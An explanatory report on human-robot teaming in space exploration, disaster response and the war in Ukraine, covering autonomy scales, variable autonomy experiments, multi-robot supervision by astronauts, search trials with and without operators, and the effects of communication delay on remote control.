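# Human-Robot Teams in Space Exploration, Disaster Response and Military Operations: Coordination, Trust and Oversight

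## What human-robot teams do in space, disasters and war

A human-robot team is one or more people and one or more robots that depend on each other's work in a shared mission. Space agencies, rescue services and armies use these teams in places that people can reach only at great expense or risk. The operator, the person who directs or supervises a robot during a mission, may stand a few metres from it or orbit hundreds of kilometres above it.

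On 17 June 2013 the astronaut Chris Cassidy, aboard the International Space Station, used a rover called K10 to survey a test yard at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The yard stood in for the far side of the Moon, and the survey prepared the site for a radio telescope. Later that summer two other astronauts, Luca Parmitano and Karen Nyberg, had the rover unroll a mock telescope made of plastic film and then inspect it, as Fong recounts in *Human-robot teaming for space exploration*.

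The Sand Creek Fire had been burning in southwestern Montana since the start of August. Mother Jones reports that fire managers used drones to look for heat from embers still smouldering on steep slopes among weakened trees, so that crews did not have to do all the searching on foot.

On 25 April 2026 a Ukrainian unit used a ground robot to evacuate a 77-year-old woman who was walking out of the contested ground near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. There were too many Russian drones in the air for an ordinary evacuation, according to Defense News' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers, haul ammo* (2026). The robot carried a blanket on which an operator had painted "Grandma, get on!", and a reconnaissance drone flew overhead.

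In all three cases, people chose the task and followed the machine's progress from a distance. Engineers most want to change how much of the remaining work the machine can do.

### From remote control to teamwork

Suppose a fire crew sends a small tracked robot into a smoke-filled building ahead of a firefighter. In teleoperation, or direct remote control, the operator commands each movement, such as driving forward, turning left, stopping or tilting the camera. The robot can go where the operator cannot, but it makes no decisions, and the search stops whenever the video from its camera freezes.

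In supervisory control, the operator sets a goal, such as searching the ground floor for people, and watches while the robot plans and carries out the movements. The robot may continue until the operator steps in, or it may finish one instruction, report and wait for the next. In both cases, the robot detects and steers around obstacles such as fallen beams using its onboard computer, so a slow link delays its next instruction but not its reaction to an obstacle. In teleoperation, the operator steers the robot over the link, so the same delay makes the operator correct for a position the robot has already left.

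The astronauts of 2013 used K10 both ways. Under manual control they sent single commands to drive or to point the camera; under supervisory control they sent a whole sequence of tasks. The link added at most half a second of delay, which is far gentler than anything a crew on Earth would face in driving a rover on Mars. (Surface Avatar, a later series of experiments between the station and robots in Germany, took the comparison further.)

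Teamwork goes beyond delegation because the person's next step depends on what the robot has found, and the robot's next job depends on what the person needs. Fong classifies robots' work by whether it happens before a crew arrives, alongside the crew, or after it has left. In June 2009, the robot K10 spent 52 hours scouting Black Point Lava Flow in Arizona. Planners used its images to redraw routes for two crews, who drove a prototype lunar vehicle there about two months later. For the western part of the site, the original plan followed Apollo practice and had the crew visit each spot only once. The new plan was quite different and left room for the crew to replan on the way. Each crew drove one route planned without the robot's data and one planned with it, in different areas. The trial had only four drives, so it is more useful as an illustration of the benefit of scouting than as a measurement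 of it.

K10 also did follow-up work. In 2010, it revisited parts of Haughton Crater in the Canadian Arctic that geologists had mapped a year earlier. The rover confirmed their map in several places and added detail in others.

In both campaigns, the robot and the crew worked weeks or months apart, and Fong concluded that such loose coupling may be best. People still interact more slowly with robots than with each other, and a robot easily gets in a person's way. But the firefighter at the door cannot wait weeks, so a building search needs the close coupling that Fong was wary of.

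Armies have another reason to move beyond remote control. Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, two retired US Army leaders whose analysis Military Times describes, argue that a brigade cannot use robots in large numbers if each one needs a soldier to operate it. They expect soldiers to go from operating one system to supervising several, then to coordinating mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and eventually to commanding whole formations of robots.

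### The basic terms

A robot's level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting in a task it does without asking a person. The level can differ from one part of a job to the next. The robot in the burning building might climb stairs unaided but wait for permission to push open a door. Engineers call it variable autonomy when the operator can raise or lower the level during the search.

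Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers call these levels, from lowest to highest, perception, comprehension and projection. For example, an operator might see smoke on a screen coming from under a door, understand that the room behind it is on fire, and predict that opening the door will feed the flames. In the 2013 rover tests, researchers measured all three levels by questioning the astronauts as they worked. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports that each astronaut held all three levels more than 67% of the time, which it rates as high and credits in large part to an interactive 3D display of the robot. However, the figure comes from three people with one session each, and an astronaut could still have lacked some part of the picture for nearly a third of the time.

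Workload is how much of a person's attention and effort a task takes. An operator steering through smoke with both hands has little attention left for the radio. The 2013 tests used the Bedford scale, on which people rate how much spare capacity a task leaves them.

Trust is a person's expectation that the robot will do what is needed when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is letting the robot act or following its advice. One can occur without the other. For example, a firefighter who doubts the robot's report that a room is empty may still skip the room because their air is running low. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the robot can do, so the firefighter's doubt is well calibrated only if the robot really does miss people.

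Like operators, the people a robot carries have to decide whether to rely on it. A Ukrainian platoon commander quoted in UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* admits that wounded soldiers do not always agree to ride on a robot.

### How far robots act alone in late 2026

Robots in space control much of their own movement, but people do nearly all the planning. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews these robots according to where they work. Outside space stations, large arms such as Canadarm2 move cargo and swap parts under the supervision of crew or ground staff, following written procedures that set the order of work. These arms are mature on structured tasks, but a person generally has to step in when something unexpected happens. On Mars, planners on Earth write the sequence of work and the rover controls its movements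 locally. Engineers usually model objects and their fittings in advance, and the autonomous stretches remain short.

Machine learning has begun to control how space robots move, which is a much narrower job than choosing what they should do. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (2025) describes a controller trained by trial and error for Astrobee, a free-flying robot that works inside the space station. The researchers bypassed the robot's normal control calculations and let the controller set its forces and torques directly. They tested it in simulation, prepared for flight on a granite table at Ames, and then used it to fly one of the station's three Astrobees without an astronaut's help.

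NASA is still mostly testing its humanoid robots and robotic arms for future crews. The Dexterous Robotics Team at Johnson Space Center in Houston develops them, drawing on its work with the humanoids Robonaut 2 and Valkyrie. A photograph in NASA's profile of the team, Grimm's *Reliable Robots* (2026), shows a humanoid lifting a duffel bag while a man in a virtual-reality headset holds hand controllers that apparently move the robot.

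The team's test facility, the Integrated Mobile Evaluation Testbed for Robotic Operations (iMETRO), contains full-scale copies of spacecraft hatches, a laboratory freezer and storage units. *Design of the iMETRO Facility* (Dunkelberger, Sheetz and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate room where an operator works through camera views, as on a real mission, and five emergency stops spread around the floor. NASA reports that in one trial there, a robot arm used software from the company PickNik to recognise a hatch, turn the latch and open the door, then move cargo bags between the hatch and a bin.

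How autonomous a robot is in such a demonstration depends on how much people prepared beforehand. *The iMETRO Dynamic Simulation*, by Hart, Dunkelberger and colleagues, describes a cargo-handling demonstration that the team built in a simulator and had running on the real arm in less than a day. The arm followed positions that programmers had set in advance for every action except raising the lid of a storage bench and grasping the cargo bag. To grasp the bag, it used a camera to find the handle, which the team had marked with red tape. Such preparation is reasonable engineering for a spacecraft cabin, where the designers control the surroundings, but it would be of little use in a recently burned house.

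Disaster services routinely use drones but use ground robots much less. US agencies fly drones to map fires, find hotspots and ignite controlled burns, and they now have established positions for drone pilots, managers and data specialists, according to Mother Jones. Human crews also flew the drones in the surviving records from Hurricane Ian. In June, the US Forest Service and its partners tested robotic ground vehicles in Georgia. The vehicles carried up to 800 pounds (about 360 kg) of hose, tools, water and medical supplies over rocky tracks and slopes. The Forest Service does not consider them ready for routine use.

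The largest deployment by far is in Ukraine, whose ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry data reported in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Most were simple supply runs. The count may be inflated because units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend the points on equipment, but a fourfold rise is probably too large to come from overreporting alone. Evacuations are much rarer than supply runs, and ground robots account for at most 0.3% of medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026).

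Soldiers steer most of these machines from a distance. The Straits Times' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes operators at screens in a command centre, holding controllers. Kirichenko's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026) describes an armed robot that reportedly held a front-line position alone for 45 days, but it was under remote control and needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. When President Zelenskyy announced that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) cautioned that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous".

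A few units have gone further. Ukraine's Lava regiment sent one robot along a 20-kilometre supply route to build a 3D model of it with a laser scanner. A second robot then used the model to drive the route, with cameras to detect the road and obstacles. *93% of route without operator*, from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, reports that the operator took over for 1.4 kilometres. UNIAN and UA.News omit this and report a drive of nearly 20 kilometres without intervention. A battalion commander in the regiment says the operator is turning from a driver into a dispatcher, and that the goal is for one dispatcher to handle several vehicles. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports a longer operation, based on the equipment maker's account. The Lava drive shows that supervisory control can work under fire on a route scanned beforehand, but it is weaker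 evidence that it can work on unscanned ground.

### What makes each setting hard

Distance is the main obstacle in space. РБК-Україна's *Колонізація не лише для людей* reports that signal delays range from a few seconds for a robot on the Moon to more than 20 minutes for one on Mars. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel 1.2 kilometres in 20 minutes, so nobody on Earth can steer it around a rock.

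Putting the operator closer, in orbit or in a lunar base, shortens the delay but uses scarce crew time. Shaun Azimi, who leads the Dexterous Robotics Team, estimates that crews spend about a third of their time on routine chores such as hauling rubbish and cargo (Natarajan, 2026, *Rice and NASA launch world's first open-source remote space robotics simulator*). A NASA planning estimate that Dunkelberger and colleagues cite is much lower, at 24.7 hours for two people over 28 days, or under half an hour per person per day. But it covers only maintenance, and the same mission needs 1,500 kilograms of supplies. If both figures are roughly right, robots could save more crew time by carrying things than by doing maintenance.

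In disaster response, the operator is much closer to the robot than in space missions, but nobody has surveyed the site since the disaster changed it. A floor plan shows the building as it stood before the fire, and the stairs on it may be gone. The team is often new too, since firefighters, medics and a robot crew from another agency may meet for the first time at the scene, with no shared habits about who asks for what. The operator may not know which rooms matter to the firefighter, and the firefighter may not know what the robot's camera can show through smoke. Defined roles and ordering procedures, such as those US fire agencies have for drones, help with this, but only among people who have trained under them.

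In war, human-robot teams also face an opponent who wants them to fail. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in Dnes.bg's *Украински робот взриви сграда, контролирана от руснаците* attributes 75 to 80% of ground robot losses to small attack drones and very few to jamming, the best-known method, which disrupts a radio link with noise. This is one soldier's estimate, and it partly reflects existing defences, since units increasingly control explosive-carrying robots over optical cables that cannot be jammed.

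Decoys can fool operators as well as sensors. The Snake Island Institute describes decoy howitzers that move on robotic platforms, have barrels warmed by solar-powered heaters and emit smoke as if firing. Movement and heat on a screen are therefore weak evidence that a target is real.

Some of these robots are used to kill. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun on Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot fired on targets. A person operated the gun remotely, with AI assistance in targeting. Unlike cargo robots, armed robots operated this way raise the question of how much the operator must understand and control to be accountable for the shot.

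In all three settings, mistakes have serious consequences, help is far away, and conditions are seldom those the designers foresaw. The consequences differ, though. Huang and colleagues describe trial and error in orbit as expensive and potentially hazardous, and note that records of failures in space are scarce, so learning systems have little to learn from. Ukrainian ground robots mostly cost between $1,000 and $64,000, and a platoon can lose three or four in a week, UNIAN reports. An army at war can therefore learn from wrecked machines in a way that a space agency cannot. In a rescue, the robot may be expendable, but someone can die if the team misses a room.

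Unforeseen conditions are also the main reason to keep a person in the team. Fong argues that engineers cannot practically develop and test a solution for every odd case, so people should supply high-level guidance when the robot cannot handle a situation on its own. Teams must then divide control between people and robots, keep working over a bad communications link, maintain a shared understanding of the task, rely on the robot as much as its abilities warrant, and decide how many robots one person can supervise. Rescue services and armies must also fit robots into their units, protect the people nearby, and decide who has authority when a robot carries a weapon.

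## Dividing control between the person and the robot

### Scales of autonomy

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, published a ten-step scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. Engineers still use it. In shortened form, it runs:

1. The computer gives no help. The person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer lists all the options.
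3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto its choice, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
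10. The computer decides and does everything, and ignores the person.

The biggest practical change comes between steps 5 and 6. If the operator does not answer, a robot at step 5 does nothing, while a robot at step 6 goes ahead. The choice between them therefore matters most where messages often fail to arrive.

A single number can't show how automation differs between parts of a task, though. The armed robot that landed on Kinburn Spit used AI to help with targeting, but a person operated the gun, so it would rank higher on the scale for finding targets than for shooting at them. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers then choose a level of automation for each stage.

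The search robots that entered the DARPA Subterranean Challenge are a good test of the scheme. In this competition, run by the research agency of the US Department of Defense, teams sent robots into unfamiliar tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces to find objects such as backpacks, phones and mannequins standing in for survivors. A team scored a point for each object it identified correctly and located to within five metres. For the final, in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, the organisers hid 40 objects and let each team send only 45 reports. A team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for the top score and came second on the tie-break. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, describe its system. One of its ground robots would rank roughly like this:

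| Stage | Who does what | Level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The robot scans its surroundings with a laser and cameras without waiting for orders. | High |
| Analysing it | Software names each object and works out its position. The operator checks both. | Medium |
| Deciding | The robots share out the areas to search, and the operator can redirect them. Only the operator decides which finds to report. | High for routes, low for reports |
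| Acting | The robot drives itself. The operator sends the report. | High for driving, low for reporting |

The low level of automation for reporting was sensible because the team had set its object detector to miss as little as possible, so it raised many false alarms, and the rules of the final left only five reports to spare. Parasuraman and his co-authors recommend this kind of reasoning. They say designers should first consider how automation will affect the operator's workload, situation awareness and skills, and whether it will make the operator careless about checking. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of a mistake would be.

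Scales of autonomy describe a robot better than they predict what its operator will do. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with David Kaber that such models may not match operators' behaviour in complex systems, and they want research to move from artificial tasks to real working environments. The scales also don't account for an operator's mood. One CSIRO operator said he had wanted to intervene more on a day when trouble with the robots had put him in a bad mood, although he thought the course might also have been harder.

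### Changing the level during a mission

On the Lava regiment's supply run in Ukraine, the operator took over from the robot for part of the route. Responders at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011 drove their robots by remote control throughout, although the machines had some autonomous functions. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) attributes the responders' reliance on remote control to a lack of trust, and tests whether switching control between operator and robot during a mission helps.

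Variable autonomy needs a rule about who may change the robot's level of autonomy. In human-initiative control, only the operator may change it. In mixed-initiative control, the operator and the software both may, and each can overrule the other. Chiou and his colleagues also tried robot-initiative control, in which the operator had to accept whatever level the software chose. Their small wheeled robot had only two levels. The operator either steered it with a joypad or clicked a point on a map and let it drive there.

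People and software switched for different reasons. In the group's earlier experiments, some operators drifted back to the level they liked best. Some switched in advance, for instance by taking the joypad as soon as the sensor readings became noisy, and others waited until the robot was doing badly. The software reacted only to poor progress. A route planner, using a map without any unexpected obstacles, continually calculated how fast the robot ought to be moving towards its goal. The software subtracted the robot's actual speed to get an error, *e*, and then smoothed it so that a brief pause would not count:

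*E*(now) = 0.06 × *e*(now) + 0.94 × *E*(previous)

In the first version, the level changed whenever the smoothed error, *E*, passed 0.07 metres per second. The robot's limited acceleration capped the error at 0.1 metres per second, so a robot that stopped completely would trigger a change after about 20 updates. The researchers found the values 0.06 and 0.07 by replaying earlier trials and looking for settings that reproduced the moments when people had switched.

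Even so, the software changed level far too often in a pilot test. For the second version, the researchers replaced the sharp threshold with overlapping grades of small, medium and large error, a technique called fuzzy logic. They also stopped the software from switching while the robot was reversing, because whoever was driving was probably already getting it out of trouble.

When this version changed the level, the operator heard an aircraft's engine-failure alarm and a synthetic voice naming the new level, and saw a notice on the screen. Without such a signal, an operator might put down the joypad, believing the robot was driving itself, while the robot waited for joypad input. Nobody would then be in control, and the operator might not notice for some time, since a robot can stand still for many reasons. In one of the CSIRO team's runs, a robot squeezed through a narrow gap and then stopped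 because the software had not generated its next task. An operator on the same team said he could not know about a motor fault until he checked that robot and saw that it had not moved.

The person and the software can also repeatedly take control from each other. Chiou and his colleagues saw this when they moved from a simulator to a real robot in a university building. Operators had to search offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented victims. Some drove closer to a sign to read it, or struggled to get past a box that was missing from the map. The software compared their progress with the planned route, counted the detour or delay as poor performance, and switched the robot to autonomy.

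The number of switches fits this account. On average, operators changed the level 9.1 times per run under human-initiative control. Under mixed-initiative control, they changed it 11.7 times and the software changed it another 3.4 times. Some of the operators' changes were probably attempts to take control back. Runs in which the software intervened more often also took longer, but slow driving triggered the software, so the interventions may not have caused the delay.

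There is decent evidence for letting the operator switch control modes, but much weaker evidence for letting the software switch too. In the simulator, 16 people finished the course in an average of 374 seconds with mixed-initiative control, compared with 418 seconds with human-initiative control, when only they could switch. They also reported a lower workload with mixed-initiative control. However, they had done the human-initiative runs seven months earlier on the same course, so practice may explain some of the gain. The test in the real building avoided this problem by rotating the order of the runs. Its 12 participants averaged 366 seconds with remote control alone, 328 seconds with human-initiative control, and 350 seconds with mixed-initiative control. Only the difference between human-initiative and remote control was statistically significant.

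Operators also make bad decisions about when to switch control. One from the CSIRO team recalled a cave run in which he and a colleague took over because they lacked confidence in the robots' autonomy, and ended up rolling the robots over and damaging them.

### One astronaut and four robots

Surface Avatar was a series of experiments by the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the European Space Agency (ESA). From 2022 to 2025, astronauts on the International Space Station commanded robots at a mock Martian site in Oberpfaffenhofen, near Munich. The astronaut could control a robot directly, share control with it, or delegate a whole task and supervise, an arrangement that Lii, Krueger and colleagues (2024) call "scalable autonomy". This was human-initiative control because the astronaut chose the mode, but the astronaut had to choose for several robots.

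In the first main session, in July 2023, Frank Rubio had three robots take a seismometer off a lander and place it on the ground. He worked mostly by pointing and clicking, and took direct control with a force-feedback device when needed, according to ESA's *Orbiting astronaut oversees robot team on Earth*.

In the final and most demanding session, on 24 July 2025, Jonny Kim commanded four robots: Rollin' Justin, a humanoid; Interact, a rover with an arm; and two four-legged robots, the small Bert and the larger Spot. His first job was to collect sample containers scattered over the site. Spot searched for them by itself and carried them to a handover station, where Justin picked them up and took them to a lander. When Spot's gripper missed a container, its software detected the failure and tried again. Spot also waited for Justin to clear the station before looking for the next container.

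DLR and ESA describe Justin's part differently. DLR's *Marching towards Mars* (2025) reports that both robots collected the samples autonomously, but ESA's *Human minds, robotic hands* reports that Kim guided Justin with a mixture of direct control and preset commands. If ESA's more detailed version is right, Kim could leave Spot to work on its own but still had to attend to Justin. The screen helped him do this by letting him switch between a robot's own camera view and a map of the whole site.

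The second job was to explore a cave. Kim drove Interact to the entrance with Bert in its basket, used the rover's arm to clear a boulder, and set Bert down. The team on the ground had deliberately jammed one of Bert's legs so that Kim would have to deal with an unexpected failure. He trained Bert to walk on three legs by having it try different gaits and rating them until it found one that worked. He then steered it through the cave by joystick, watching through its camera.

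DLR also provided a chatbot called Neal AI, built on a language model from the French company Mistral AI. In the uses DLR describes, the chatbot answered Kim's questions about the robots, the control unit and the screen during training beforehand, although DLR presents it as real-time support. A crew on Mars might need such help much more, because an answer from Earth could take up to 40 minutes.

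Kim completed every task, including the optional ones, in two and a half hours. This showed that one person could run the team in this test, and it probably taught the engineers a lot about their interface. But nobody repeated the tasks under direct control alone, so the time saved by delegation is unknown. Neither agency's account gives error counts or times for individual tasks. The engineers had also made the job easier by designing sample tubes that stay upright however a robot turns them. The designers had modelled the interface on strategy games, and Kim played a lot of video games growing up, as he recalled in a post quoted in ESA's *A robotic real time strategy game in space* (2025). Another astronaut might learn the interface more slowly.

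Earlier sessions did produce some measurements. Seidel, Schmidt and colleagues report in *Toward Space Exploration on Legs* that three astronauts commanded Bert in 2024. In January, one astronaut walked the robot around and described targets. In July, two others each had 25 minutes to find some loose screws and pick one up with a magnet on Bert's arm. Both succeeded, spending about 10 minutes finding the screws and walking Bert to them, and the remaining 15 picking one up.

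The pickup was slow because the astronauts steered the arm directly, with a lag, a low frame rate and a flat picture that made depth hard to judge. A laser pointer meant to help them aim was slightly misaligned, and one astronaut sometimes mixed up the joystick's directions. Both astronauts relied heavily on a second view from another robot or a watchtower, and rated it 6 out of 7.

Some of Bert's movements were automatic. Its arm returned to the centre before it walked, because it could not balance otherwise, and it sat down when the astronaut switched on the magnet. Staff told the astronauts about these movements in advance to avoid confusion. Such briefings are a simple remedy for the handover problem, but they work only for changes that designers can predict.

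All three astronauts completed all their tasks, which is encouraging but gives little indication of where the system would break down. The timings are more useful because they suggest that delegating the fiddly work at the end of a journey would save the most time. Kim delegated this kind of work a year later, when Spot collected the containers.

### Searching with and without an operator

Robinson and her colleagues at CSIRO and Monash University compared the same robots on the same course with and without a person directing them, which Surface Avatar did not do. Their study covers 16 missions and ten hours, but four of the missions were hour-long cave runs that the team had recorded earlier, all with an operator. The comparison uses only the other 12, which were half-hour missions run over three days at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane.

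The researchers built a different course each day from fences, barrels and barriers, and hid 16 objects in it. Most runs used three robots, two tracked and one four-legged, and two runs used four. In half the runs, the operator could redirect the robots or drive them at any time. In the other half, the robots explored by themselves, and the operator could only confirm their finds, without correcting a wrong label or position. "Robots alone" therefore means that the robots controlled the search, but a person still made the final decision on what to report. In every run, safety staff followed the robots and could stop them in an emergency.

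With an operator directing them, the robots found 90 of 96 objects. Alone, they found 81. The average hides large differences between the six pairs of runs, which the paper's mission logs make clear:

| Pair of runs | Objects found with an operator directing (of 16) | Objects found by robots alone (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
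| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |

(The right-hand column adds up to 79 because the published total of 81 apparently includes two objects that the robots found after time had run out.)

Most of the operators' advantage comes from a single pair of runs. On the second course, an added obstacle left only a narrow gap. In the run without an operator, a robot got through the gap and then stopped because it had no new task. In the matching run, the operator got the robots past the obstacle. But in the other pair on the same course, the robots found as many objects alone as with an operator, so luck also played a part. Robinson and her colleagues conclude that robots alone can match a human-robot team when the ground is easy and the layout predictable. The three ties support this, but six pairs are too few to show how often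 the robots would get stuck.

The other measures also mostly favour the operators. Their robots travelled 9.5 kilometres, compared with 8.3 for robots alone, and covered about 17,700 square metres, compared with 15,900. They found their first object after an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds, 38 seconds sooner than robots alone. Two safety events occurred with an operator in charge and three without. The paper presents this as a 34% lower rate, but one more fall with an operator in charge would have erased the difference.

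Operators who were directing robots took longer to deal with what the robots found. On average, they looked at a detection after 1 minute 43 seconds, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when the robots ran alone. Submitting the report then took another 1 minute 41 seconds, compared with 31 seconds. Some of this gap may be due to the operator-led run always coming first, since the operator had already seen most of the objects by the second run. But steering the robots may also have left less time for reading their reports, and in a real search a delay of a minute or two could matter to a casualty.

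Operators seldom drove the robots by hand. The paper gives the share of mission time as 7.6% in one place and 1.25% in another. About 70% of the time, they used what the team calls directed autonomy, in which the operator assigns tasks or marks areas to search first and the robots work out the rest. Operators stepped in to save time, to get robots through narrow gaps or over rough ground, to send them to promising areas, and to keep them from crowding into the same place. After a robot got an object's position slightly wrong, one operator located it by clicking around the map. He doubted that the team would have scored that point without him.

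Operators rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they were in charge. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they would intervene less in future, and one concluded he should "just leave them be" unless he had a clear reason to step in.

These results are from 2022, and in some ways they make the system look better than it would in ordinary use. Each operator had taken part in about 100 earlier runs, and both knew the robots and the test site well. A fire crew borrowing the robots for a day could not expect to do as well. The courses were also easier than real caves. In the four earlier cave runs, the teams found only 16 of 44 objects, and the operator spotted two of those 16 on the map.

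A more recent field test puts one person in charge of a similar team but gives the robots harder work. Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, sent robots to find rocks and patches of coloured sand in a Swiss quarry that stood in for the Moon, and to examine them with instruments. Water damage disabled one of the five robots they had prepared before the final 40-minute mission. The operator could let the robots choose their own objectives, give one a specific task, or drive it. Geologists at a second station picked the exact spots to measure.

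The researchers report an autonomy ratio of 86%, which can make the robots seem more productive than they were. The ratio compares the time robots worked without help with the time the operator spent driving or repairing them, and it counts planning as work. By another measure in the paper, the robots were idle or planning for 52% of the mission. That figure is also unreliable, because one robot's software recorded the robot as planning most of the time, including while it was taking measurements. Without that robot, the figure is 38%.

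The operator was busy for 78% of the mission: 31% driving robots or their arms, 27% monitoring and 20% troubleshooting. This was far more hands-on control than in the CSIRO runs, partly because of bad luck. The lost robot was the one that could detect rocks automatically, so the operator had to mark targets by hand, and a software fault initially stopped another robot from working by itself. But the operator also had to position a robot precisely before it could take a measurement, much as the astronauts had to line up Bert's magnet with a screw. The robots completed 14 of 17 measurements, and most failures happened when a robot was too far from its target.

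The quarry test did not include a run without an operator, so it does not update the CSIRO comparison. But it suggests that a robot team can take over much of the driving and searching before it can take over tasks that involve touching things. Oberacker and colleagues recommend adding a second person just for remote control, so the main operator can keep watching the rest of the team.

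## Working over slow, weak or broken links

The astronauts who took 15 minutes to pick up a screw with Bert's magnet had one of the better communication links in spaceflight. Messages from the Moon or Mars take much longer to arrive, messages from a collapsed building may not arrive at all, and in Ukraine an enemy is trying to block messages.

### What delay does to remote control

Suppose an operator is lowering a peg towards a hole over a link with a three-second delay. She sees the peg drifting left and nudges it right. The screen still shows it drifting left, so she nudges it again. By the time the first correction appears, the peg has gone too far right. The harder she tries to steer continuously, the more the peg swings from side to side.

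In the 1960s, Thomas Sheridan, later co-author of the ten-step autonomy scale, and William Ferrell studied this problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Their volunteers used a simple remote gripper to pick up a small block, with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reports that most operators hit on the same solution without being taught it. They made a move, waited to see the result, and then made the next move. This makes the total time easy to estimate, as Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had begun to show:

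time with delay = time without delay + (number of waits × round-trip delay)

A job of 20 moves that takes 100 seconds without delay takes 160 seconds with a 3-second round trip, because each move adds a 3-second wait. With a 20-minute round trip, the waits add 400 minutes, and the job takes about 6.7 hours. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* (Farajiparvar, Ying and Pandya, 2020) gives a fuller formula that also includes the operator's reaction time at each move and one extra delay. With reactions of 0.2 seconds, it would raise the 160 seconds to about 167.

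The estimate also works for more capable robot arms. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) delayed the operator's picture by 3.5 seconds by threading one tape through two video recorders. Three people stacked blocks, moved pegs between holes and fitted a plate over a peg. Completion time rose linearly with the number of waits, and the tasks took roughly ten times as long as without delay.

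The delay hurt precise positioning most. When there was no delay, Black's subjects made up for the flat television picture by wiggling the peg around the hole until they could judge its depth. They could not do that when each wiggle took 3.5 seconds to appear. Their hands also drifted while they waited, so Black recommended a lock to hold the controls still.

How much this matters in space depends on where the robot is. Fong, Zumbado and colleagues (2013), in *Space Telerobotics*, put the round trip to low orbit at a few hundred milliseconds. Light needs about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, but a relay satellite raises that to five or six, according to Black. If flight controllers also have to review a request, a robot on the Moon waits about five minutes for an answer, according to Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*. For Mars, Marquez, in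 *Unique Considerations for Human-Robotic Interaction in Human Spaceflight*, gives 4 to 24 minutes each way. The 20-move job would then take:

| Link from Earth | Round trip | Time for the job |
|---|---|---|
| Low orbit | A few tenths of a second | Under 2 minutes |
| Moon, light travel alone | 2.6 seconds | About 2.5 minutes |
| Moon, through a relay | 5 to 6 seconds | About 3.5 minutes |
| Moon, with controllers reviewing every move | About 5 minutes | About 1.7 hours |
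| Mars | 8 to 48 minutes | 2.7 to 16 hours |

Even the last row is optimistic, because Mars teams generally send commands once a day, so 20 moves that each needed a reply would take about 20 days. About every two years, the Sun also comes between Earth and Mars and interrupts communication.

Short delays can also impair remote driving, though researchers disagree about how long a delay has to be to do so. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), drivers of a small robot first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025), Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman had 29 students drive a simulated car through city traffic and found no significant harm from a delay of 150 milliseconds compared with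 50. But they also cite simulator studies in which driving got worse at delays between 150 and 250 milliseconds.

Handling objects can tolerate a little more delay, if success is the only measure. In *Human-Robot Interface for Teleoperated Robotized Planetary Sample Collection and Assembly* (2024), a one-second round trip did not reduce the success rate for fitting a sample into a slot, but a two-second round trip reduced it from 90% to 65% because the operator felt the contact forces too late to respond to them. In exploration, delay slows the work before it causes failure. *Quantifying Operational Constraints of Low-Latency Telerobotics for Planetary Surface Operations* (2017) found that exploration took two and a half times as long with a 2.6-second delay as with a delay of 0.4 seconds or less, which supports putting the operator in orbit around the Moon.

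People can drive a lunar rover from Earth despite a delay if they go slowly. *Lunar Terrain Vehicle (LTV) Remote Teleoperation Studies Under Four Lunar Communication Latencies* (Litaker, Beaton and colleagues, 2025) examined whether an operator could cover six kilometres in 24 hours. In a NASA simulator, every operator got through all the terrain, even with an eight-second delay. At the longer delays, they tended to set a cruise speed of 1 to 1.5 kilometres per hour, so the rover moved only two or three metres before they saw the result. At that pace, six kilometres would take four to six hours without stops.

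These results don't show how much worse an eight-second delay is than a four-second one, because the drivers in the longer-delay study had better driving aids and about three hours of training instead of 30 minutes. The operators thought it would take 20 to 100 hours of training to become about 60% proficient.

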